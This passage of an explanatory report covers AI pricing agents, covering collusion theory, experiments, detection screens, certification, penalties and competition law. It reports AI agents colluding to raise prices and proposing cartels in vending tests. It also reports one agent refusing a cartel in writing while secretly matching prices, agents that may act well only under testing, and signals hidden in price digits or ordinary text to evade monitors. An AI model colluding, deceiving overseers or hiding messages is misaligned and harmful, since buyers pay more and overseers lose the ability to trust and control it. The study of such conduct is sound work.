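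An experiment with human participants gives this objection some support. In *How to Disrupt a Market*, Gallo, Heath and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to make illegal online markets work less well. Disrupting some deliveries reduced sellers' earnings but also helped a dominant seller emerge. A failed delivery is different from a cap on trades, and a cap on market share would directly prevent dominance. Still, the result shows that making trade harder for sellers can concentrate a market.

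A market without limits isn't neutral either. If agents accept the first offer, the deployer with the fastest computers wins, and that is unlikely to be a newcomer. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues for proportional restrictions on agents, based on cost, volume or demonstrated harm, instead of indiscriminate exclusion. The formula S / (g × T) is proportional in this sense because it applies to every seller, requires large ones to put up more money, and loosens for everyone when detection gets faster.

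The formula still favours sellers that have money. If a newcomer builds its bond from its earnings and its cap grows by 10% a day, it needs about seven weeks to go from five trades a day to 500. That may be long enough for an incumbent to copy its product. The operator could let newcomers start at 20 trades a day, but with a $150 penalty and a two-day delay, each dishonest newcomer would then profit by $450.

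*The Market Is the Reward* (2026) recommends testing market rules by changing them while keeping the agents the same. Such a test of caps could compare the number of buyers cheated by fraudulent newcomers with the number of sales lost by honest ones.

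## Detecting and preventing collusion

Ratings, escrow and bonds do little about collusion because hardly anyone reports it. A buyer may complain about a phone with a worn battery, but a phone sold at a cartel's price arrives exactly as ordered. Sellers can also keep prices high without communicating. This is called tacit collusion, and it leaves no agreement for an investigator to find.

### Why rivals can keep prices high

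Suppose two sellers' agents each set a price for the same refurbished phone once a day. If both keep the price high, each makes C = $10 a day. If they compete, each makes N = $4. An agent that undercuts the other's high price makes D = $18 that day, but the other competes from then on, so each makes $4 a day.

Let d be the value today of a dollar of tomorrow's profit. Colluding forever is worth C / (1 − d), and undercutting is worth D plus $4 a day from tomorrow. The cartel is stable when

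C / (1 − d) ≥ D + dN / (1 − d)

which simplifies to

d ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

In this example the threshold is 8/14, or about 0.57.

Now suppose the sellers face an expected fine of $2 a day, but only while they collude. C falls to $8, and the threshold rises to 10/14, or about 0.71. At an expected fine of $6 the threshold reaches 1, because collusion then earns no more than competition.

Software can easily meet a threshold of 0.71, because a deployer who discounts the future at 10% a year values a dollar received tomorrow at more than 99.9 cents today. The expected fine has to take nearly all of the $6 gain to break up a cartel of such patient sellers.

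Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, extend the condition to sellers that may not notice an undercut. If the other seller notices with probability r, the threshold becomes

(D − C) / (D − C + r(C − N))

Cartels are harder to maintain when sellers can't see each other's prices, because undercutting is less likely to be detected. If two sellers each make $10 per round by colluding and $4 by competing, one that undercuts the other might make $18 per round until it is detected and both go back to competing. When detection after each round is certain, collusion lasts only if sellers value the next round's profits at least 0.57 times as much as this round's. That threshold rises to 0.73 when the chance of detection is 50% per round, and to 0.93 when it is 10%. Having more sellers also makes collusion harder. If five sellers split the same total profits,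 each makes $4 by colluding and $1.60 by competing. A seller that can still make $18 by undercutting then has much more to gain, and the threshold is 0.85 even when detection is certain.

The condition shows whether a cartel would last, but not whether one would form, because competing at $4 a day is also stable. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that theory does not predict which outcome a given pair of agents will reach, so finding out requires experiments.

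### From learning algorithms to language models

In the best-known early experiment, from 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues simulated sellers that used Q-learning. With this method, a program estimates by trial and error what each price will earn. The programs could not communicate and were not instructed to collude, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price.

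Garra (2026) notes in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* that such programs need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. Other learning methods often don't collude. Bichler and colleagues tested several on sellers of identical goods, and most ended up charging close to cost. Those that learned only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to reach those prices. At one price a minute, 10 million rounds would take 19 years.

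Some evidence also comes from real markets. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which pricing algorithms raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted them.

Language models can reach collusive prices without being trained to do so. In experiments first published in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two agents running on GPT-4 sell competing products for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, although nobody had told the agents to collude.

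The wording of the prompt had a large effect on prices. Agents told not to undermine profitability charged more than agents encouraged to explore and told that lower prices sell more. Their prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly price, which is what a single owner of both sellers would charge. To find out why, the researchers reset some finished runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war. Its prices rose, so reasoning about price wars was at least part of the cause.

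Garra repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first prompt and 29% with the second. They went above the monopoly level in only about 5% of runs with the first prompt and in none with the second.

In these experiments, agents could communicate only through prices. When agents can talk, they sometimes collude openly. Models did so in the vending tests and in the auction simulation mentioned earlier, where bidding agents had an optional chat channel.

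### Which agents collude most

Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers while keeping the market the same. Each unit cost $1 to supply. With two sellers, the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was about $1.92. Most agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" agents had instructions to value the next round's profit at 95% of the current round's.

| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 |
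|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient agent, one that wants only immediate profit | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient agents, only one of which sees the other's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| A 32-billion-parameter and a 14-billion-parameter model | $1.78 | 21% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that is still learning | $1.58 | 8% |
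| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

Prices never settled in the Q-learning and five-agent markets, so those rows show the average of the lowest final price.

The last three rows understate the problem, because the competitive price falls as sellers join. Under the paper's demand formula, the competitive price is about $1.37 with three sellers and $1.31 with five. Three agents charged $2.00, which is 46% more than the competitive price and exactly the monopoly price for three sellers. Adding sellers weakened collusion, but five agents did not reach the competitive price within 1,000 rounds and still charged at least 15% more.

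Collusion can harm buyers far more than it benefits sellers. Two patient agents running on GPT-5-mini charged $2.31, well above the monopoly price. By the same formula, each would have earned only about 7% more than by competing, while buyers paid 57% more.

Bichler and colleagues found that the way a deployer sets up an agent also affects whether prices stay high. In their market, buyers purchased only from the cheapest seller. Agents that saw the raw history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round kept prices high. Agents that received a summary of their own profits, and only occasionally chose a set of prices to draw from at random, moved their prices towards cost. When the two types met, one agent sometimes kept its price high while the other sold just below it. The high-priced agent occasionally dropped its price for a short time to win some sales, and both agents' prices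 stayed above cost.

### Screening prices and bids

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) divides the measures used against human cartels into sanctions, leniency, monitoring, market design and governance, and proposes equivalents for AI agents. Statistical screens are the main form of monitoring. Regulators use them to look for electricity prices that stay within a narrow range, power companies that withhold supply at the same time, and contractors that take turns winning public contracts. Machine-learning screens trained on one country's cartel cases have also worked in other countries.

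Prices that move together are weak evidence of collusion on their own. In Garra's repeat of the GPT-4 experiment, the two sellers' prices followed each other closely, but in many runs they stayed closer to the competitive price than to the monopoly price.

A shared cost increase produces the same pattern. If replacement batteries become $10 more expensive, honest phone sellers will all raise their prices at about the same time. A screen should therefore track prices minus costs, and compare them with those of sellers elsewhere who buy the same batteries. It should also check whether prices fall again when batteries get cheaper, although honest sellers can be slow to cut prices too.

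Idowu and colleagues suggest replaying AI agents' past interactions under changed conditions, a test that is impossible with people. An operator could give copies of both phone agents the same increase in battery costs, but hide each one's prices from the other. If the copies still raise their prices by $10, costs probably explain the increase. If they raise them much less, the original agents were probably reacting to each other. That result would justify an investigation but would not prove collusion, since honest sellers also watch their competitors. The operator would also need access to the agents, which deployers may refuse.

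Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms when cartels are rare. Suppose an operator screens 10,000 product markets, 100 of which have cartels. The screen correctly flags 90 of the markets with cartels (90%) and wrongly flags 495 of the honest ones (5%). If the operator fined every seller in the flagged markets, it would punish sellers in more than five honest markets for each market with a cartel.

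Suppose auditors then examine all 585 flagged markets. If they confirm 90% of the real cartels and wrongly confirm 2% of the honest markets, they end up with 81 cartels and about 10 honest markets. At $500 an audit, this costs about $3,600 per cartel found. These error rates are invented, and the second stage helps this much only if the auditors use different evidence from the screen. An honest market flagged because its costs rose will also look like a cartel to auditors who rely on the same prices.

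### What prompts and logs reveal

An agent's instructions can mislead an auditor. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes tests of a small version of DeepSeek-R1 in a similar two-seller market. Agents prompted to maximise profit charged $1.67 on average. Adding an instruction to avoid collusion raised the average to $1.90 and reduced their profit. The same instruction cut GPT-5.4's average price from $1.55 to $1.47, the competitive level.

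Telling agents not to collude pushed GPT-5-mini's prices too low. In Keppo and colleagues' market, two patient agents given this instruction charged $1.04, barely more than cost. By the paper's demand formula, each would have earned about a tenth of the normal competitive profit. Deployers would have a strong reason to delete the instruction, and selection pressure would favour those who did.

Logs of a model's reasoning are not much more reliable. In experiments reported with the certification proposal, a pattern in DeepSeek's internal activity distinguished more collusive rounds from more competitive ones. Adding or subtracting this pattern while the model reasoned moved its average price anywhere from $1.49 to $1.77. Another AI model read the reasoning and estimated the probability of collusion, but its estimate stayed between 32% and 34% throughout, and a panel of seven AI judges did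 no better.

*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine models and found that honest reasoning does not reliably accompany competitive pricing. The most collusive model openly said it intended to cooperate, but its stated reasoning did not match how it set prices. The model whose stated reasoning best matched its decisions still charged more than the competitive price.

Logs can still expose deliberate cartels. When the DeepSeek agents were prompted to collude, an AI judge's average suspicion score rose from 3.4 to 6.4 out of 10. Idowu and colleagues recommend that platforms keep records of messages, bids and changes to agents' memory, and audit some agents at random so that agents can't behave well only when they expect an inspection. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that auditors should also record the price history each agent receives and how often it sets prices.

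### Certifying agents before they trade

Since prompts and reasoning reveal so little, the certification proposal would judge agents by their behaviour. Before an agent could set prices in a real market, it would have to pass simulated ones. The proposal sets out several requirements:

- The tests stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers can't train for them.
- An agent passes by pricing sensibly near the competitive level. Low profit isn't enough, since an agent can also make little money by charging far too much.
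- It faces copies of itself as well as known colluders and known competitors.
- The certificate covers one prompt template, and lapses if the deployer adds instructions, retrains the model or alters its internal activity.

Researchers can know the exact competitive price in a simulated market, but not in a real one. However, simulated markets may be too simple to predict behaviour in real ones. When the researchers added random changes in demand of up to 50%, collusion remained about as strong, but they did not test large markets with many products and sellers that come and go.

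A certificate for a model and prompt may also cover too little. The agents in Bichler and colleagues' market priced differently depending on the form of their price history, and an agent's opponents matter too. Twenty models with ten set-ups each would make 200 possible agents and 20,100 possible pairings. Testing them all would be expensive, and a small deployer with an unusual set-up might have to pay for its own tests.

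Agents might also recognise when they are being tested and compete only then. The proposal compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran cleanly during emissions tests but polluted on the road. It suggests looking for signs of test awareness in the model's internal activity, since it may not appear in the written reasoning.

### Limiting what sellers can tell each other

Restricting communication makes it harder to form a cartel and harder for its members to notice when one of them cheats. Idowu and colleagues suggest sealed bids, messages limited to what the task requires, changing pseudonyms, and delayed or aggregated information about competitors. The European Commission took a similar approach with container shipping companies that had been publicly announcing future price increases. It made them stop publishing non-binding price intentions but did not fine them.

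In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, hiding one seller's past prices from the other reduced prices from 22% above the competitive level to 7% above it. Prices are harder to hide in an open marketplace because buyers need to compare them. A phone seller could send an agent posing as a buyer to collect its competitors' prices.

Agents might also hide messages inside permitted ones. Idowu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models exchanged secrets in ordinary-looking text without an overseer noticing. If sellers can set prices to the cent, they can also use the last two digits of a price, such as the 37 in $209.37, to send one of 100 prearranged signals. An operator could require whole-dollar prices and replace free text with a form, but agents could still signal through the timing or order of their offers. Sellers can also collude tacitly, without any code, by responding to each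 other's prices.

### Rewarding the seller that cuts its price

Keppo and colleagues cite research by Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest showing that platforms can destabilise collusion by steering buyers towards cheaper sellers. Steering increases D, the undercutter's profit for the day, in the cartel condition. If a top ranking raises D from $18 to $30, the threshold rises from 0.57 to 0.77.

That would not be enough against the patient agents in the experiments, which value the next round's profit at 95% of the current round's. D would have to exceed $124 to tempt them. Protecting the price-cutter from retaliation would be more effective. If the price-cutter could keep a high ranking after the other seller matched its price, and so make $9.60 a day instead of $4, the threshold would be just over 0.95.

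Banerjee's "two-stage price drop rule", described by Idowu and colleagues, offers this protection as a payment. It guarantees revenue to the first seller to leave a cartel if the others cut their prices to punish it. In the phone example, a guarantee of $10 a day would make undercutting better than colluding, however patient the sellers were. In theory the operator never has to pay, because the offer alone prevents a cartel from lasting.

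Both schemes have weaknesses. A ranking based on price alone would favour phones with worn batteries, and sellers could lower the listed price while raising the delivery charge. With a revenue guarantee, sellers might stage a cartel and a price war to collect the payment.

### Fines and damages

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) reports one of the most detailed tests of penalties. Two firms chose how much of each of two goods to produce, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms could collude by dividing the market, with each specialising in one good. AI agents ran the firms using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, with either the same model for both firms or a different one for each.

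Software compared the firms' output and market shares with fixed thresholds. It first issued warnings, then fined firms 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and could eventually suspend them. Agents received a notice of their status every round and could recover their standing by dividing the market less.

Without rules, 50% of 90 runs ended in severe market division. A written ban in the prompt reduced this only to 44%, while the enforced penalties reduced it to 6%. When both firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, the ban made market division worse on average. The same model had obeyed an instruction not to collude in Keppo and colleagues' market, perhaps because it is easier to see how to obey when the only decision is a price.

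The penalties mostly corrected behaviour after it had started. The software took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. How much buyers gained is less clear, because the researchers measured success by market share and specialisation, which were also among the triggers for penalties. Agents could have avoided fines by producing some of both goods while keeping total output low. The experiment also had no separate group of honest markets, so it can't show how often the software would fine honest firms.

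Small fines had much less effect. In one test from the certification proposal, an AI "warden" with instructions to fine the DeepSeek sellers as little as possible took about 4% of their profits. The average price went from $1.67 to $1.64, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the phone cartel, 4% of each seller's profit would be 40 cents a day, compared with a gain of $6 from colluding.

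Garra compared putting a warning in the prompt with deducting expected damages from profits. The warning lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. The deduction brought prices close to that level, and they no longer differed clearly between the two versions of the original prompt.

The form of the penalty can matter as much as its size. In a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, which Garra describes, a fixed fine does not change the price that a surviving cartel eventually charges, because the fine is the same whether the cartel overcharges by $10 or $30. Damages that grow with the overcharge do lower the price, but to calculate them, the operator has to estimate what the competitive price would have been.

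### Immunity for the first to report

Leniency programmes give the first cartel member to confess immunity or a reduced fine. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel. Idowu and colleagues propose the same for AI agents, with smaller rewards for later reports. They also suggest paying separate whistleblower agents to look for collusion.

Immunity alone may not be enough. If the expected $2 fine in the phone example also applies on the day a seller undercuts, D is $16 and the threshold is 0.67. Immunity for a seller that reports the cartel that day would raise D back to $18, but the threshold only to 0.71.

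A reward for reporting has a larger effect. If the $2 expected fine comes from a one-in-30 daily chance of a $60 fine, a $50 reward raises D to $68 and the threshold to 0.94. The reward has to stay below the $60 fine on the other seller, because with a $100 reward, one person with two accounts could stage a cartel, report it and make $40. If the operator doubled the fine to $120, it could safely offer $110, which would raise the threshold to 0.98.

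Rewards also encourage false reports about competitors, so someone has to check the evidence. This is especially hard with tacit collusion, where there may be no agreement to reveal. An agent may keep its price high because that has worked before, with no record describing this as collusion. A deployer could hand over its agent's price history and settings, but these might not be enough to distinguish collusion from caution.

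### Agents built on the same model

When sellers use the same model, they may arrive at the same price without communicating. Two agents selling phones with the same costs and sales data could both choose $219 because the model tends to produce that price. Idowu and colleagues therefore recommend a mix of models, training methods and developers.

The evidence that mixing different language models reduces collusion is weak. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely lowered the price, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market without rules, pairs from different companies averaged 3.2 on a collusion scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.0 for pairs of the same model. Mixing a language model with a Q-learning program worked much better, but a marketplace operator can't easily require sellers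 to use a less capable kind of software.

A new seller that doesn't follow the others can be more disruptive. When a fourth mobile operator entered the French market in 2012, the existing three stopped holding back cheap plans and launched low-cost brands of their own. Garra added a seller that set prices at random, which lowered prices more than either the warning or the expected damages did. The AI agents even charged less than their most profitable price in the new market, so honest sellers might also lose money. A marketplace operator could run such a seller itself, but it would then compete with the sellers whose offers it ranks.

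## Competition law when agents make the agreement

A marketplace operator can fine colluding sellers or expel them. Competition authorities can impose much larger fines on the firms behind the agents, and some countries also imprison people who run cartels. These penalties add a lot to S in the deterrence condition, but only for illegal conduct. US and EU law punish agreements between firms, not high prices. Two phone sellers break the law if they agree to charge $219, but not if each arrives at that price by watching the other, even though buyers pay the same in both cases.

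### What counts as an agreement

The main US rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal without asking whether it raised prices. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

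Plaintiffs rarely have direct proof of a conspiracy. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explains how they can make a case without it. Besides parallel prices, they need "plus factors", such as a motive to collude, behaviour that would be irrational for a competing firm, or signs that the firms exchanged assurances. The first two factors are weaker evidence in a market with only a few sellers, because each seller expects its rivals to match any price cut, and that alone may keep it from cutting prices.

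EU law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of taking the risks of competition. If one phone seller tells another that its price will rise to $219 on Monday, and the other says nothing and stays in the market, that may count as a concerted practice, even without a promise. But firms are still allowed to watch their rivals' prices and respond to them.

Both systems apply to firms and people. An AI agent is neither, so a prosecutor has to connect what it did to its deployer.

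### A cartel that people set up

In the simplest case, people agree to fix prices and use agents to do it. In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used pricing software to keep to the deal. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) calls this kind of conduct "unambiguously illegal".

The prosecutor has to prove only that the people agreed. The software may make this easier, because two deployers who told their agents on the same afternoon never to go below $219 have left a written record. Occasional lapses from the agreed price are no defence, since under US law the offence is complete once the firms have agreed. This is the strongest of the four cases, and the main difficulty is finding the cartel.

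### Rivals that share a pricing supplier

Competitors may also take pricing advice from the same supplier. Lawyers compare this to a wheel, with the supplier as the hub and the competitors as the spokes. Courts automatically condemn the arrangement only if it has a "rim", an agreement among the competitors themselves. Without a rim, each firm has only a separate contract with the supplier.

Two US appeals courts have considered this question for hotels that used pricing software from a company called Cendyn.

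| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Court and date | Ninth Circuit, August 2025 | Third Circuit, July 2026 |
| Did the plaintiffs allege that Cendyn pooled rivals' confidential data? | No | Yes |
| Did they argue on appeal that the hotels had agreed with each other? | No, they dropped this claim | Yes |
| Alleged share of recommended prices that hotels accepted | 90% | 90% |
| Result | Case dismissed | Case can continue |

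In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), hotels had separately licensed the same supplier's software over about ten years. The Ninth Circuit held that higher prices after several competitors hired the same supplier were not enough to show a violation of competition law, because nothing in the licences limited the hotels' ability to compete. In April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

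The Atlantic City complaint describes something closer to a cartel. It alleges that the software combined the casino-hotels' live, unpublished prices and occupancy figures, and that each hotel knew the others were contributing. In 2022 the hotels allegedly rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25% more for them. Leaving rooms empty is odd for a casino, because it also loses potential gamblers. The hotels could override the recommended prices, but Cendyn allegedly scored them on how often they did. The court had to assume these allegations were true, and the plaintiffs still have to prove them.

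In *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) see a potential conflict between the two rulings. The plaintiffs made different allegations, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. The rulings suggest that competitors may use the same supplier but take a serious legal risk if they share confidential information through it. The Third Circuit quotes a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC): if "a guy named Bob" may not collect everyone's confidential pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either.

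Under this test, two phone sellers risk breaking the law if the company providing their agents uses one seller's private costs or planned prices to advise the other, and both sellers know it. Running their agents on the same AI model doesn't by itself break the law.

### RealPage and the new state laws

The largest case of this kind concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US government sued the company in August 2024. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage used landlords' confidential data to recommend rents to their competitors. The government also objected to "guardrails" that overrode the model in ways that tended to raise rents.

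The settlement, which Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported in May that a judge had approved, restricts how the software works:

- With narrow exceptions, it can't use competitors' unpublished data when it recommends a rent.
- Developers can train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
- Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and must set their own conditions for accepting one automatically.
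- Any limit on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases.
- A monitor checks compliance for three years, with a possible extension of up to 18 months.

A company that prices phones for several competing sellers could adopt most of these rules. But the 12-month limit reflects the usual length of a lease, and phone prices go out of date much faster. The Department of Justice says that the right limits depend on the industry.

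RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company would pay no damages under the federal deal. Renters' own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large landlords produced settlements of nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). None of these settlements decides whether the software was illegal, and some states are still pursuing RealPage.

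California changed its competition law in October 2025. *AB 325* (GovBuddy, 2025) defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The data can be public, so the definition covers many ordinary pricing tools. But using one is illegal only as part of a conspiracy, or if someone coerces another party into adopting the recommended price. Legislators dropped an earlier draft's ban on algorithms that rely on competitors' unpublished data, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025).

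The law also makes it easier to bring a case. Plaintiffs have to show that a conspiracy is plausible, but they no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

The ban on coercion matters to marketplace operators because it applies even without an agreement between sellers, and because the law does not define coercion. An operator that demotes sellers for rejecting its recommended price of $219 risks breaking the ban. Ranking cheaper phones higher, without recommending a price, is probably safer.

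New York's law focuses on residential rents, while California's covers all markets, according to Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith in *AB 325 and SB 763*. A phone marketplace would therefore fall under California's law but not New York's.

### Shared systems in Europe

The main EU precedent on shared systems is the Court of Justice's 2016 judgment in *Eturas*. The administrator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system messaged the travel agencies using it to announce a 3% cap on online discounts, then built the cap into the software. An agency had to take extra steps to offer a larger discount.

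The court held that an agency could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice if it knew about the message and did not object. Sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it, although other evidence might. An agency could defend itself by showing that it had objected publicly, reported the cap to the authorities or regularly offered larger discounts.

In March 2026 the CMA began investigating whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared sensitive information through a tool run by the data company CoStar, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*. Slaughter and May's *CMA offers guidance on mitigating algorithm risks* (2026) reports that the European Commission has said it has several algorithmic pricing investigations under way.

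### Agents that agree in messages nobody reads

In the cases so far, people chose the software and at least some of them knew what it did. An AI agent may form a cartel on its own while its deployer sees only the profits. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that is told to find the lowest price and agrees with other buyers' agents that none of them will pay suppliers more than a set amount.

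Suppose three firms that refurbish phones use agents to buy broken ones from the public. Competition would bring the price to $100, but the agents agree to pay no more than $80. This is a buyers' cartel, and the law generally treats it like price-fixing by sellers. Each firm sees a $20 saving per phone and has no obvious reason to ask how its agent achieved it. People who sell their phones get $20 less, and others will keep theirs, so refurbished phones may become scarcer and more expensive.

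A prosecutor would have to prove that the agents reached an understanding and that their deployers are responsible for it. Proving the understanding may be easier with agents than with people, if someone kept the messages and the agents did not use coded language.

It is less certain whether a deployer is liable for an agreement its AI agents make. US companies are generally liable for what employees do in the course of their work, even against instructions, and a court could treat AI agents the same way. But US courts also describe an illegal agreement as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", so a deployer could argue that it made no such commitment.

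EU law offers a clearer route to liability. In *VM Remonts* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a firm is liable for an outside contractor's part in bid-rigging if the contractor worked under the firm's direction or control, if the firm knew of the scheme and meant to contribute, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the scheme and accepted the risk. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a pricing algorithm remains under the control of the firm that uses it. In the vending tests, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in every arena game. A deployer that gives such a model a profit target and a chat channel would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen collusion.

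In the UK, the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) similarly says that a business is responsible if its agent does something illegal. The guidance covers consumer protection, so it does not settle who is liable for a cartel.

A civil case against the deployer looks fairly strong in Europe and plausible in the US. A US criminal case against a manager who did not know about the agreement would be weak, because conviction requires proof of intent.

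If liability depends on knowledge, as in *Eturas*, deployers have a reason not to read their agents' messages. A deployer that checks the logs, finds a cartel and does nothing is worse off than one that never looked. Holding deployers responsible for whatever their agents agree to would remove the advantage of not looking.

An agent's refusal to collude may also prove less than it seems. In one of the vending tests, Claude Fable 5 rejected a cartel in writing while privately planning to match the other sellers' prices. A written refusal would help a real seller's defence if it did the same, and matching prices is legal on its own. If an agent proposes a cartel and the others refuse, there is no agreement to punish under Section 1, although the FTC can challenge invitations to collude under a separate law.

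### High prices without any contact

If two agents keep phone prices high just by reacting to each other, a prosecutor has almost no case in either the US or the EU. The experiments in the previous section show that language models can do this without communicating. A price pattern that would persuade an economist of collusion may still not persuade a court, because sellers that understand their market would likely produce the same pattern.

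The deployer's instructions don't necessarily help establish an agreement. Telling an agent to avoid price wars shows what the deployer wanted, but a seller may decide that on its own. A deployer could also test 50 prompts, keep the most profitable one and end up with a collusive agent without contacting a rival.

In the UK, the CMA can also use a market investigation to act against coordination without proving that the firms reached any understanding. It could, for example, limit how quickly sellers see each other's prices. Such a remedy can end the harm, but it is a weak deterrent because the sellers keep what they have already earned. In the earlier example, each phone seller made $6 a day more by colluding than by competing, so after 1,000 days it would keep an extra $6,000.

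### Driving out rivals

A seller acting alone can also break competition law, but usually only if it has substantial market power. In the US, Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids monopolising a market or attempting to. EU law forbids abuse of a dominant position. Being large is legal in both places, and so is becoming large by selling better products.

Predatory pricing means selling at a loss to drive rivals out. US plaintiffs have to show that the price was below an appropriate measure of cost and that the seller was likely to recover its losses later. EU law presumes abuse when a dominant firm charges less than its average variable cost, which is the per-unit average of the costs that rise and fall with output. A price above that but below average total cost is illegal only if the firm was trying to eliminate a competitor. EU authorities don't have to prove that the firm could recover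 its losses.

Suppose a phone costs $180 to buy and refurbish, and an agent sells it for $160. A small seller may do this anywhere. A dominant seller in the EU would probably be breaking the law. In the US, the result depends on whether the seller could recover its loss after its rivals leave. If the agent sells 1,000 phones at a loss of $20 each and then charges $10 above the competitive price, it has to sell 2,000 more to recover the $20,000. This would be difficult if rivals could restart their agents the next day.

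Limits on newcomers' trades could make predation easier. At 100 phones a day, the dominant seller would recover its losses in 20 days. If a newcomer's cap starts at five trades a day and grows by 10% a day, it could sell only about 34 phones a day after those 20 days. An operator that limits newcomers should watch for large sellers that suddenly price below cost.

An agent's records may matter more in these cases than in parallel-pricing cases, because under EU law the outcome sometimes depends on whether the firm planned to eliminate a rival. Fable 5's written plan to turn a competitor into a dependent customer is the kind of evidence authorities once had to look for in executives' emails. But a court would still have to decide whether an agent's plan counts as its deployer's plan.

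Setting conditions on supply can be illegal even if the seller isn't dominant. Opus 5 offered rival vending operators cheap stock if they followed its retail prices. If a rival accepts, the two have an agreement about prices. EU law treats a supplier's control of resale prices as a serious restriction. A US court would have to decide whether the agreement was price-fixing between competitors or a supplier's condition on resale. Price-fixing between competitors is automatically illegal, while the court would judge a resale condition under the rule of reason.

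The government also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for rent-pricing software, arguing that rivals could compete only by collecting landlords' confidential data too. The settlement left that claim undecided. The CMA also cites research by Nikandrova and Parekh in which language-model agents learned to exclude competitors without being told to.

### Fines when detection is rare

UK competition fines can reach 10% of a firm's annual turnover. Suppose a phone seller with an annual turnover of $1 million makes an extra $60,000 by colluding for a year. The largest possible fine is $100,000, which deters the seller only if the chance of detection and proof is above 60%. If that chance is 10%, the fine would have to exceed $600,000. If the cartel lasts five years, the seller gains $300,000, and the fine alone can't deter it even if detection and proof are certain.

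The cap is less of a problem for firms that also sell other products. If phones make up a tenth of a firm's $10 million turnover, the maximum fine is $1 million, which deters the one-year cartel at any p above 0.06. The rule is therefore weakest against small, specialised sellers, which may be common in agent marketplaces.

Damages can add more, because US victims can claim three times what they were overcharged. If a seller's gain equals the overcharge and the seller pays only its own share of the damages, the threat of damages deters it when p is above one third. A court can also make one cartel member pay for the whole group's overcharges, which makes the threat much larger for a firm that can afford to pay.

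Even the RealPage settlements might not have been enough to deter the alleged conduct. If the defendants had expected a one-in-ten chance of paying $360 million, that risk would have deterred them only from a scheme worth less than $36 million to them in total. A companion law in California raised the maximum criminal fine for companies to $6 million and created civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to Alston & Bird (2025). At the same one-in-ten chance, these maximums would deter schemes worth up to $600,000 and $100,000, respectively.

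The penalties also come late. Renters began suing RealPage in late 2022, and the court approved their settlements about four years later. In the first section's illustration, ruthless agents took over almost the whole market in less than two years, so a fine after four years would come too late to stop their spread.

Raising the probability of detection is at least as important as raising fines. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) now offers leniency to firms that confess to sharing sensitive information through a common algorithm, and pays informants up to £250,000. It also uses AI agents to look for possible breaches of competition and consumer law. Prosecuting individuals can deter managers whose firms couldn't pay a large fine, but it works less well if they can truthfully say they didn't know what their agents were doing.

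### Whether to change the law

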